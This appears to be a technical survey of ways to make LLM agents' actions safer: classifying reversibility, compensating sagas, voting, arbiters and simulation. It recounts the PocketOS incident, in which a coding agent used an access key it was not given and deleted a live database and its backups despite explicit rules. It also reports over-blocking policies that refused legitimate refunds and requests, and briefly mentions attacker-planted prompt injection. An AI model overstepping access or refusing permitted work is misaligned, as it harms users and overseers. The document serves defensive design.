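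The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. That figure measures false alarms and gives no information about missed actions, which are the greater danger. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their cues may fail on unusual pages, and some likely failures are easy to predict:

- A link, or a menu that saves automatically, can change data without any button.
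- A poorly built site may delete something in response to a GET request.
- A site may use POST for a harmless search, which would make the agent abandon its earlier pages for no reason.

The check on requests also comes too late to prevent a deletion. It keeps the agent's search consistent afterward but does not restore the data.

A GET request can do harm even on a well-built site, because the web address can carry private data to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded runs in which text planted by an attacker had misdirected an agent, and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. Requiring approval before every write would have stopped 18 of these actions. Their rule also requires approval for web requests to unlisted addresses once the agent has read any data, and it would have stopped all 29. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it required only nine more approvals than the write-only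 rule, but both rules interrupted each run about 1.6 times on average.

### Blocking every action that has no known inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter policy in *POLAR*. Before an agent makes a call that changes something, their software searches for a sequence of later calls that would undo the change, and blocks the call if it finds none. The search relies on a catalogue that a person writes for each type of business, listing which tools undo which others and under what conditions.

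Every step in the undo sequence receives a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1. An inverse that works only under some condition scores 0 if the condition does not hold, and compensation loses points for costs such as a cancellation fee. Steps that use something up or have an effect outside the system score 0. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step,

score of sequence = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n),

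and the software blocks any call that scores below 0.80. The result is a prediction from the catalogue, because the software never carries out the undo sequence to see whether it works.

The team tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. Blocking improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 pairings of model and business. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. Results for the shop were mostly worse, and gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software had blocked that model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, which customers are often entitled to make.

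The search for inverses may have contributed little even to the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues kept only exact inverses in the catalogue. The airline catalogue has no exact inverses, so the software refused nearly every change, and the gain was 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue. Refusing may have been the right response to many of the airline requests.

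A refund agent under such a policy might never pay a refund. An action's class is therefore better used to decide how much checking the action needs than whether the agent may take it. The agent can take an action with no effect on the basis of a single sample. If an action's effects cannot be compensated for, the agent may need to take a vote across several samples, or abstain when they disagree.

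### Moving actions into a safer class

*Revisable by Design* argues that only changes to the tools or the order of work can make an action easier to undo after the agent has taken it, and that a better model or planner can't. The simplest change is to replace deletion with a milder action. Chen, Pan and colleagues did this in *STRATUS* (2025), a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. When an agent tries to delete a file, the tool moves it to a backup volume instead. The system rejects any action for which it has no undo operation.

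Saving the old state first has a similar effect. Waghmare and Sufi let a file edit be reclassified as restorable if the software confirms, before the edit, that it has saved a copy. If saving fails, the edit keeps its more severe class. The copy can restore only that file, so it can't undo a payment or message that the edit triggers.

An agent can delay messages and payments to leave time for catching mistakes. It can write an email as a draft and leave the sending to a separate step. It can also schedule a payment for the next day, so that anyone who notices a mistake can cancel the payment before the money moves.

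A hold helps only if something checks the action during that time. Suppose a fraction e of refunds are wrong, and checks find a share F(h) of the wrong ones within a hold of h hours. Then

share of refunds paid wrongly = e × (1 − F(h)).

The refund agent that acts on one sample is wrong in 23.5% of cases. If an overnight comparison with the order records finds 60% of those mistakes, the agent pays wrongly in 9.4% of cases. If nobody makes the comparison, the figure stays at 23.5% and every customer waits a day without any benefit. Unlike a vote, the comparison can also find mistakes that the model makes every time.

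The order of steps also matters. Suppose a task has twelve steps, each with a 2% chance of failing, and one of them is an irreversible payment to a customer. If the agent pays at step 3, the chance that at least one of the nine remaining steps fails is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, which would leave the customer paid and the task unfinished. Making the payment the last step avoids this risk.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

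Some tasks need several actions with lasting effects, so the agent can't leave them all to the end. Database engineers have a standard method for this, the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. They divided a long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system compensates the completed steps in reverse:

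T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to language-model agents. In its example of a trip to Germany, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. Cancelling in reverse order ensures that no remaining booking depends on a cancelled one.

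Builders need to plan for a saga's weaknesses. Other people can see and act on partial results before the system cancels them. Cancellations cost money and can fail, so the software needs a way to retry them safely. The reverse sequence starts only when something reports a failure. If the agent successfully books a hotel in the wrong city, no step has failed, and the saga continues.

Chang and Geng therefore add separate model calls that check each step, and a permanent log of completed actions. One of their experiments illustrates why the log is useful. An accident at 1:00 pm tripled travel times to and from an airport while friends were on their way to a wedding. DeepSeek R1, working alone, made a new plan in which the driver left for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed actions can't reliably compensate them.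 The experiments are worked examples of only four planning problems, using models from early 2025. They give no success rates and involved no real bookings or cancellations.

STRATUS provides stronger evidence. Its agents repair a faulty cloud service in transactions of at most 20 commands. Before each transaction, the system records the state and measures how serious the fault is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

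where the weights w are positive. If severity is no higher after the last command, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them, starting with the most recent.

Chen and colleagues use this rule to prove that severity at the end of any transaction is never higher than when the repair began. A transaction that the system keeps has not raised severity, and one that it undoes returns the service to its state before that transaction, so the result follows by induction. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly, which the team acknowledges is hard in practice.

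The guarantee also does not rule out all harm. In one of the team's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a failed repair before the system brings it back to 15, and customers using the service in those minutes could notice. An action that destroys data without setting off an alert would not raise the measured severity.

On 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, the team compared the full system with two reduced versions.

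| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts, undoing each failure | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Repeated attempts were worthwhile when failed ones were undone. Without the undo step, they solved only one extra problem for almost six times the cost, because each attempt started from the damage left by the last. The sample was small, at thirteen problems. In eight problems from a second set, the agents could succeed more easily by restarting the failed components, which would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

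### Waiting until the state behind an output is secure

Fault-tolerant computers save their state regularly and, after a crash, continue from the last saved state. This works for everything inside the computer but not for what it has already sent out. A cash machine, for example, can restore its memory but can't take back the banknotes it has dispensed. Engineers call this the output commit problem. They solve it by delaying each output until the state that produced it is guaranteed to be recoverable.

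The same problem affects agents. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer and crashes before recording the payment. When it restarts from its last saved state, the refund still appears to be due, so the agent pays again. To prevent this, the software first writes the decision and a unique reference number to permanent storage, then sends the payment request with that number. After a restart, it finds the number and resends the same request, and a payment service that recognises the number does not pay twice.

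A system can survive a crash as long as it can recover the state behind the payment. The builder also has to make sure that state is correct to guard against the agent's own mistakes. If a refund depends on a returned parcel, for example, the payment should wait until the warehouse has inspected the parcel. But an agent can't delay every output until the end, since it may need a customer's answer to continue. Delay makes most sense for outputs whose effects nobody can offset later.

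The information behind an agent's output is sometimes found to be wrong much later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, argues that every outside commitment should remain traceable to the internal record that authorised it. If a shop discovers that its agent has been using an outdated refund policy, staff can then trace which payments relied on it.

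### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives that date, which matches an April 25 post in which the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026).

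The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the key worked in the live system as well as the test one. Explicit safety rules in the project's settings did not stop the agent.

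Railway stored PocketOS's backups on the same volume as its data, so the command that deleted the data also erased the backups. Someone sorting the agent's possible actions in advance might have called this deletion compensable because PocketOS had backups. PocketOS's newest remaining copy was three months old. Crane's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records of people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent hours helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

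When Tom's Hardware published its report, Railway had not offered a way to recover the data. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored everything, and that it keeps disaster backups in addition to its customers' own. Neither article gives the date of the recovery. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, reports a 30-hour outage, but its summary is AI-generated.

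Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion was hard to recover from but not irreversible, because PocketOS could restore the data only with another company's help. If volume deletions had been delayed by a day or two, PocketOS could probably have cancelled the command itself. It could probably also have restored the data itself from a backup in a separate account whose keys the agent could not find. A builder can check whether an agent could delete the backups by trying to delete a disposable one with the agent's credentials and any others it could find. If that works, the real backups do not make deletion any safer.

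## Voting on the next action before carrying it out

An agent can propose a refund ten times without paying anyone, because a proposal is only text until the surrounding software acts on it. This makes it possible to vote on an action before taking it. The Space Shuttle used a similar method. Four computers running the same software all sent commands to the actuators that moved its control surfaces, so three healthy computers could overpower a faulty one. This guarded against a hardware fault in one computer but not against a mistake in the shared software, so the Shuttle also carried a fifth computer with separately written software. Voting among samples from one language model likewise doesn't guard against a mistake that the samples share.

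### The procedure

A vote on the next action has four steps:

1. The software stops the agent at one point in the task and gives the model the same instructions, history and tool results for every sample.
2. The model proposes the next action several times. The software records each proposed tool call without running it.
3. The software merges proposals that would have the same effect and counts the votes for each distinct action.
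4. If one action leads by enough, the software commits it once. Otherwise it asks for more samples, and if the votes stay split, it abstains and hands the case to a person.

Just before carrying out the chosen action, the software has to check that nothing relevant has changed since sampling began. For example, a colleague may have since paid the refund that the agent is about to issue.

All the samples start from the same history, so a mistake in it affects all of them. If the agent opened the wrong order at step 3, every refund it proposes at step 12 will be for the wrong order. If the first eleven steps only read data, the builder can repeat those too and collect one proposal from each full run, but each vote then takes twelve steps instead of one.

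When the action is a quantity, the software can average the proposals instead of counting them. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a crystal-aligning agent that is a small neural network, not a language model. The agent takes an X-ray pattern as input and chooses two angles, a robotic arm turns the crystal by those angles, and the process repeats with the new pattern. A single agent sometimes swung back and forth or took a detour. The team tried averaging its choices over six mirrored or rotated versions of the same pattern, and also averaging the choices of five separately trained agents. Both methods reduced the variance and generally reduced the number of turns.

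Both can also remove some systematic error. A single agent had learned to approach the target differently from different sides. Mirroring the pattern reverses the error from this habit, so part of it cancels, whereas showing the agent the same pattern again would not correct it.

Voting is safer than averaging when two good actions lie on either side of a bad one, because the average can be the bad one. If half the proposals are to turn a crystal 10 degrees left towards one suitable axis and half are to turn it 10 degrees right towards another, averaging them leaves the crystal where it is. Likewise, a refund policy may allow $40 or $60 but never $50.

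### First-to-ahead-by-k voting

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes samples when the first few all agree. The MAKER system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), instead samples until one action has k more votes than any other.

It is possible to calculate how often this picks the right action. Suppose each sample names the right action with probability p and one particular wrong action with probability 1 − p. A sequence of votes that ends with the right action k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong action wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio does not depend on w, so it holds for every such pair, and therefore

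chance that the right action wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a right action from 80% to 98.5% when a single vote has an 80% chance of being right, but lowers it from 40% to 23% when a single vote has a 40% chance. In practice, wrong votes are often split among several actions, which makes the right one more likely to win than in these calculations.

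The expected number of samples follows from the average movement of the lead. Each vote moves the right action's lead by 2p − 1 on average. At the end, the lead is k with probability P (the chance just calculated) and −k otherwise, which averages k(2P − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

expected samples = k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1).

In a task with s steps, each vote goes wrong with a probability of roughly ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep the chance of any error in the whole task below δ, the builder needs

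k ≈ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the model errs once in a thousand steps and the builder accepts a 5% chance of failure, a task of a million steps needs k = 3. A task a million times longer would need only k = 5.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

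MAKER made a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for each vote on each move. Each call gave the model a strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. With k = 3, the system solved the whole puzzle without an error. It settled most moves in the first three votes, so the harder moves added almost nothing to the cost, though one took 18 rounds.

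The formulas assume that every step is equally hard, but in the experiment a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason. A vote is most likely to fail on such steps. To reduce this risk, MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

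Overly long or badly formatted replies were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but discarding them reduced the errors that votes shared. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, both votes were wrong on many more steps. They also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing does not cause errors in all of them.

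A builder can easily copy these filters but should test them first, because length may not indicate error on harder tasks. In the Hot Mess study, longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate.

Several features of the puzzle made voting unusually easy. The prompt contained a strategy that determines a single right move from each position. Each call made only one move, and a move has only one written form, so exact matching was enough to count the votes. The team could also work out every right answer in advance, which let them measure the error rate and choose k before the full run. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle too, so the run is useful as a test of the voting.

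Voting works better on small steps because long replies rarely match. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, a 100-move reply is entirely right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-move reply is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. Under the team's formula, cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

### Web agents and split votes

Websites offer an agent many ways to do the same thing, which makes votes harder to count. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested voting with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on two sets of web tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on simulated websites and checks success automatically. Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on real websites, and another model judges the results. The WebArena-Lite scores come from three runs unless the team notes otherwise, and the Online-Mind2Web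 scores come from a single run.

| How the agent chose each action | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
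| 5 candidates, arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| 5 candidates, arbiter if the margin is small | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |
| 5 candidates, arbiter if the entropy is high | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

Increasing the number of candidate actions from one to twenty raised success on WebArena-Lite by about four points and used nineteen times as many tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, the same change lowered success by a third. That drop comes from one run, but it is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

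Lee and colleagues suspect vote splitting, which also occurs when the same refund appears in different forms across samples. For example, searches for the same product can split the vote if their wording differs.

To prevent this, the team used another model call to merge equivalent actions before counting. It compared only actions of the same type on the same part of the page, and the team instructed it to keep two actions separate if in doubt. On GoBrowse, a third and easier set of tasks, voting without merging lowered success from 83.3% with one candidate to 80.1% with 32. With merging, eight candidates scored 84.5% but sixteen only 82.1%, so merging did not fully solve the problem. For example, it could not combine clicks on two different links that lead to the same page. On some steps, the most common action may also have been wrong.

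It is right to be cautious about merging proposed actions when they are irreversible, because merging two different refunds can send money to the wrong customer, while failing to merge two equivalent ones may require a few more samples or send the case to a person.

### When to call an arbiter

Unlike a vote count, an arbiter can choose a sensible action that has only two votes. In these tests, the arbiter read the current page and the agent's earlier actions before picking a candidate. It helped most on Online-Mind2Web, where success with five candidates rose from 20.2% with a vote to 27.4% with an arbiter. A majority vote of ten arbiters raised success to 30.7%, and twenty gave 29.3%.

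An arbiter can also overrule a vote that was right. In one task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten candidates proposed scrolling down, which would have revealed the category. The arbiter instead clicked on "Pantry Staples", and the task failed. Across 495 runs, the agent succeeded in 46.9% of those where the arbiter never overruled a strong majority and 35.0% of those where it did so at least once. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because longer tasks give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority and are more likely to fail anyway.

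Lee and colleagues therefore call the arbiter only when the votes are split. They measure the split in two ways. If p(a) is the share of votes for action a, then

entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

margin = share of the leading action − share of the second.

The method, called CATTS, takes the majority action when the entropy of the votes is low (or the margin is large) and calls the arbiter otherwise. A split of nine votes to one has an entropy of 0.33 and a margin of 0.8, while a split of four, three and three has an entropy of 1.09 and a margin of 0.1. CATTS scored 47.9% on WebArena-Lite using the margin and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web using entropy.

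Those are the best scores from several thresholds tried on the same tasks, so they somewhat overstate performance. The average WebArena-Lite score across all the thresholds was 45.6%. But the choice of threshold matters little. When the team picked one using a tenth of the tasks, the score was usually only about a point below the best. CATTS also helped a newer model, Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 40.6% with it and 34.5% with a plain vote.

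CATTS still uses four to five times as many tokens as a single attempt, because it draws all its candidates at every step before checking whether they agree. In runs with ten candidates, all ten agreed at about 40% of the steps. Drawing two or three candidates first, and more only if they differ, would avoid much of the extra token use.

An arbiter does not always do better than a vote. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration*, also sampled several actions at each step and acted immediately if the samples all agreed. When the samples disagreed, voting was steadier and more accurate than asking the model to choose. They tested this on BFCL-V3, where agents call functions with set names and arguments, so equivalent actions are easy to match. They consider voting less suitable for agents that act by writing code, because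 the same action can be written in many ways. The two studies are consistent if voting works best for structured calls and an arbiter works best for actions that software can't match reliably.

Neither study measures the harm from wrong actions, and most web actions in such tests are easy to recover from. At an irreversible step, CATTS would respond to a split vote by asking the same model once more and then acting. If the vote on a payment is split, it is better for the agent to abstain or to gather different evidence, such as a simulation of what each candidate action would do.

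### Why voting did not steady a supply chain

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which even 100 votes per action were not enough. The agents played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each agent runs one business and decides every week how much to order from the next one up the chain. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Deliveries usually take two weeks.

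The team ran the 25-week game 30 times with the small model Qwen-3 4B and the same customer demand each time. Total cost averaged 1,585, but the worst run cost 2,847, and the standard deviation was 26% of the mean. They then had the model propose each order 10 or 100 times and placed the most common one. Orders still varied substantially from run to run, and some were extreme. Using the median proposal gave similar results.

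Long and colleagues attribute this to a poor ordering policy. For example, the agents overreact to backlogs and ignore stock that is already on its way. But a poor policy alone would go wrong in the same way every time, so the runs would be costly but alike. Runs can differ only if some random variation remains after the vote.

A later part of their analysis explains how a little surviving variation can become a lot. Suppose two runs differ by xₜ in week t. If the agents' reactions multiply that difference by g, and the votes add a new random difference eₜ, then

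xₜ₊₁ = g·xₜ + eₜ.

Differences fade when g is below 1 and grow every week when it is above 1. The median of 100 samples varies about an eighth as much as a single sample, assuming the proposals are roughly normally distributed. But if g were 1.3 (a figure chosen for illustration), a difference would grow eightfold in eight weeks, and the game lasts 25 weeks. Voting would therefore delay the instability but not prevent it. Choosing the most common proposal may be even less stable than taking the median, because when 100 samples are spread over dozens of quantities, a few votes can decide the winner.

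A test with constant demand supports this account. Customers ordered four units every week, so all the variation came from the agents. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences were larger in later weeks and further up the chain.

Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi because a successful vote returns exactly the right move, so no small error remains to grow. Averaging leaves a small error in the crystal's angle, but the next X-ray pattern shows it and the next turn can correct it. In the Beer Game, the agents' reactions enlarge any remaining error. A builder can test whether an agent's errors will shrink or grow by starting two test copies from slightly different states and watching whether the gap between them closes. The refund agent should be fairly safe from growing errors because one customer's refund seldom affects the next, but an agent that sets prices or buys stock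 may not be.

Changing the agents' policy worked better than adding votes. Long and colleagues trained the model on simulated games, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs. The average cost fell to 952, the worst run cost 1,353, and the standard deviation halved to 13% of the mean. Limiting how much each agent could spend, which required no training, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It also lowered Llama 4 Maverick's variation between runs from 46% to 37%.

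### The refund agent with a lead of three votes

In the refund example, each sample of the last step is right with probability 0.8 when the model has understood the policy (95% of cases) and 0.1 when it has misread it. Within each case, all the wrong samples name the same refund, so the formula for two candidates applies exactly. With k = 3, the chance of paying the wrong refund is

policy understood: 0.2³/(0.8³ + 0.2³) = 1.5%,

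policy misread: 0.9³/(0.1³ + 0.9³) = 99.9%,

all cases: 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 99.9% ≈ 6.5%.

Voting reduces the error rate from 23.5% to 6.5%. It takes an average of 4.8 samples when the model interprets the policy correctly and 3.7 when it misinterprets it, or about 4.8 over all cases. The agent votes only on the last of its 12 steps, so model calls per customer rise from 12 to about 16.

| Required lead (k) | Wrong refunds when the policy is understood | Wrong refunds overall | Average samples |
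|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 8.2 |

At k = 3, the misread cases already account for 5.0 of the remaining 6.5 points, so a larger lead gains little.

Voting ends sooner in the misread cases because the model's samples agree more often when it misreads the policy (nine in ten) than when it reads it correctly (eight in ten). The first three samples all agree in 73% of misread cases and 52% of the others. As a result, 8.3% of the refunds settled in three votes are wrong, compared with 4.4% of those that take longer. Someone who treated quick agreement as a sign of safety would therefore check the refunds that are less likely to be wrong.

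These numbers depend on the example, but samples can also agree strongly on a wrong answer in real tests. Bahuguna grouped science questions by how strongly the samples from each of two small models agreed. In the group with the strongest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. The second model did better on the questions where its samples agreed least.

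Bahuguna also tested a rule for stopping early, which accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the first eight votes and otherwise took 64 votes. Accuracy was almost the same as with 64 votes every time, and the rule saved money by using 63% as many samples with one model and 71% as many with the other.

### When to abstain

Abstaining when the votes stay split can slightly raise the error rate among the actions an agent still takes. Suppose the refund agent hands a case to a person whenever no single refund leads by three votes after nine samples. It would hand over 5.3% of the cases where it understood the policy but only 0.5% of those where it misread it, so nearly all the cases reaching a person would be ones the agent understood. The error rate among the refunds it still paid would rise from 6.5% to 6.7%.

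Split votes are a more useful warning when the model's wrong answers are scattered, as they often are when it is guessing. In Mehta's study, acting only when the votes agreed made three of the four models markedly more accurate. The builder can tell from test records whether a model's wrong answers are scattered.

A better rule takes account of what a mistake costs. Let q be the chance that the winning action is right, L the loss if the agent carries out a wrong one, and c the cost of handing the case to a person, including the delay. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. If the person makes no mistakes, abstaining costs c. The agent should therefore act only if

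(1 − q)L ≤ c, or q ≥ 1 − c/L.

If a person's check costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $60, the winning refund has to be right at least 91.7% of the time to justify skipping the check. A two-vote lead gives only 89.5% accuracy, so the agent needs a three-vote lead, which gives 93.5%. If a wrong refund costs $100 or more, the requirement is at least 95%, which no lead can reach because the model misreads the policy in 5% of cases. The agent should then hand every case to a person unless some other check can catch the misreadings.

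The value of q has to come from tests. A builder who knew only that samples were usually right 80% of the time would use the voting formula to predict 99.9% accuracy from a lead of five, when the true figure is 94.9%. Mouzouni's safer method is to run the whole voting procedure on cases with known answers and count how often the winner is right.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, provide evidence that the number of approvals required should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. Setting the threshold this way, instead of using a simple majority, reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Also allowing for correlations between the models' errors reduced it to 50.8. By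 their analysis, a committee should require more approvals before acting when wrongly approving something is the more serious mistake.

Li and Hai's results also suggest that asking the agent's own model to approve its action adds little. Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, and a majority of three reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. Models from different families did better, but the underlying scores that Li and Hai infer from the votes still had a correlation of about 0.6. By their formula, a majority of infinitely many such models, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign if the models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

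For an irreversible step, these results lead to a rule with three conditions. The agent commits the action only if all of them hold, and otherwise hands the case to a person:

1. Software outside the model has confirmed that the agent has the information it needs, that the situation is as the agent assumes, and that someone has authorised this particular action.
2. One action is k votes ahead within a set number of samples.
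3. In tests, actions that won in this way were right at least 1 − c/L of the time.

The first condition comes from *Designing for Doubt*, which proposes that when the condition isn't met, the agent should ask for the missing information, make one limited check of the situation, or pass the decision to a person. Its experiment tested seven models on 144 simulated requests in personnel management and computer operations. Something essential was missing in 120 of the requests, and the agent had everything it needed in the other 24.

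Putting the rule in the prompt had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o stopped at 83% of the hazardous requests, up from 53%, but it completed only 4% of the legitimate ones, down from 79%. Software that checked each tool call before it ran stopped 87.5 to 91% of the hazardous requests, depending on the model, and let the agents complete 75 to 92% of the legitimate ones. There were only 24 legitimate requests, so each one changes the completion rate by about four points.

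A refund that the agent has misread can still meet all three conditions. The order may exist, the customer may have asked for the money, the votes may agree, and the test results may be good enough on average. If the shop can write part of its refund policy as fixed rules, ordinary code can check the winning refund against those rules before the agent pays it.

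## Simulating what an action would do

Voting finds the action a model proposes most often, but it doesn't predict what that action would do. Eight of ten samples may propose deleting a folder that another program still needs. A world model predicts the result of each action, so the software can drop some bad actions before the agent takes them. The world model can be an ordinary language model prompted to make the prediction, a model trained on records of past actions, or a program that imitates the environment.

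### Planning one action at a time

The usual way to plan with such predictions comes from control engineering, where it goes by the name of model predictive control. An agent that uses it repeats five steps:

1. The model proposes several candidate actions, and the software holds them back.
2. The world model predicts the result of each candidate, and sometimes of a few further actions after it.
3. A scorer, usually another model call, rates how far each predicted result advances the task.
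4. The software commits the first action of the best-scoring sequence.
5. The agent observes the real result and starts again.

Observing the real result after every action stops prediction errors from piling up over a long task. This does not help with an irreversible action, because the agent observes the result only after it has acted on the wrong prediction.

Drawing more candidate actions makes it more likely that a good one is among them. Drawing several predictions for each candidate and averaging their scores reduces the random error in that candidate's score, but not the bias. Doing both multiplies the number of simulations, so five candidates with four predictions each take twenty simulations for every action the agent carries out.

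### WebDreamer and the first web simulators

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to websites, where an agent often cannot undo an order or a changed setting. Its system, WebDreamer, used GPT-4o to propose actions, remove the irrelevant ones and describe in words how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o then scored each description as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the software averaged the scores over several simulations.

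| Method | Success on VisualWebArena | Success on Online-Mind2Web | Time per task (VisualWebArena) | Real actions per task (VisualWebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 17.6% | 26.0% | 68–88 seconds | 3.4–5.1 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 179–234 seconds | 4.1–5.2 |
| Search with real backtracking | 26.2% | Not feasible | 749–972 seconds | 9.9–13.6 |

The ranges cover three simulated websites. The search method did best, but it had to reset the site whenever it went back, which isn't possible on a real shopping site. The gain on Online-Mind2Web comes from only 100 tasks, so part of it may be due to chance. Simulation seems to have helped, because scoring the candidates without predicting their results improved performance on the shopping tasks only slightly.

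WebDreamer worked best when it looked one action ahead. Looking two or three ahead still beat acting directly, but by less. To look more than one action ahead, the model had to propose its next action on a page it had only predicted, and it tended to propose a helpful-sounding action that the page did not offer. Every sequence then seemed likely to succeed, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

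The models of that time were poor at predicting what an action would do. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed four of them a web page and an action, and asked which of two pages would come next. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong option was a similar page from the same task, so the test was harder than telling a useful click from a useless one. In a second test, GPT-4o had to pick the right action from ten. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it also saw the true result of each action, which suggests that better predictions would help models choose actions.

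Agents that decide for themselves when to simulate may not benefit even from accurate predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an accurate simulator, made by cloning the environment, in games and simulated robot tasks. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse with it on average. Some rarely called it, and others misread its output. Requiring agents to simulate did not reliably help either. Builders should therefore have the surrounding software run the simulations and compare the scores, and test whether this improves the agent's choices.

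### Letting the simulator read the live system

WebDreamer predicted an action's results from a screenshot and general knowledge. That can't work for a company's records, because no model can guess what is in a particular customer's account. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), the simulator can look up that information.

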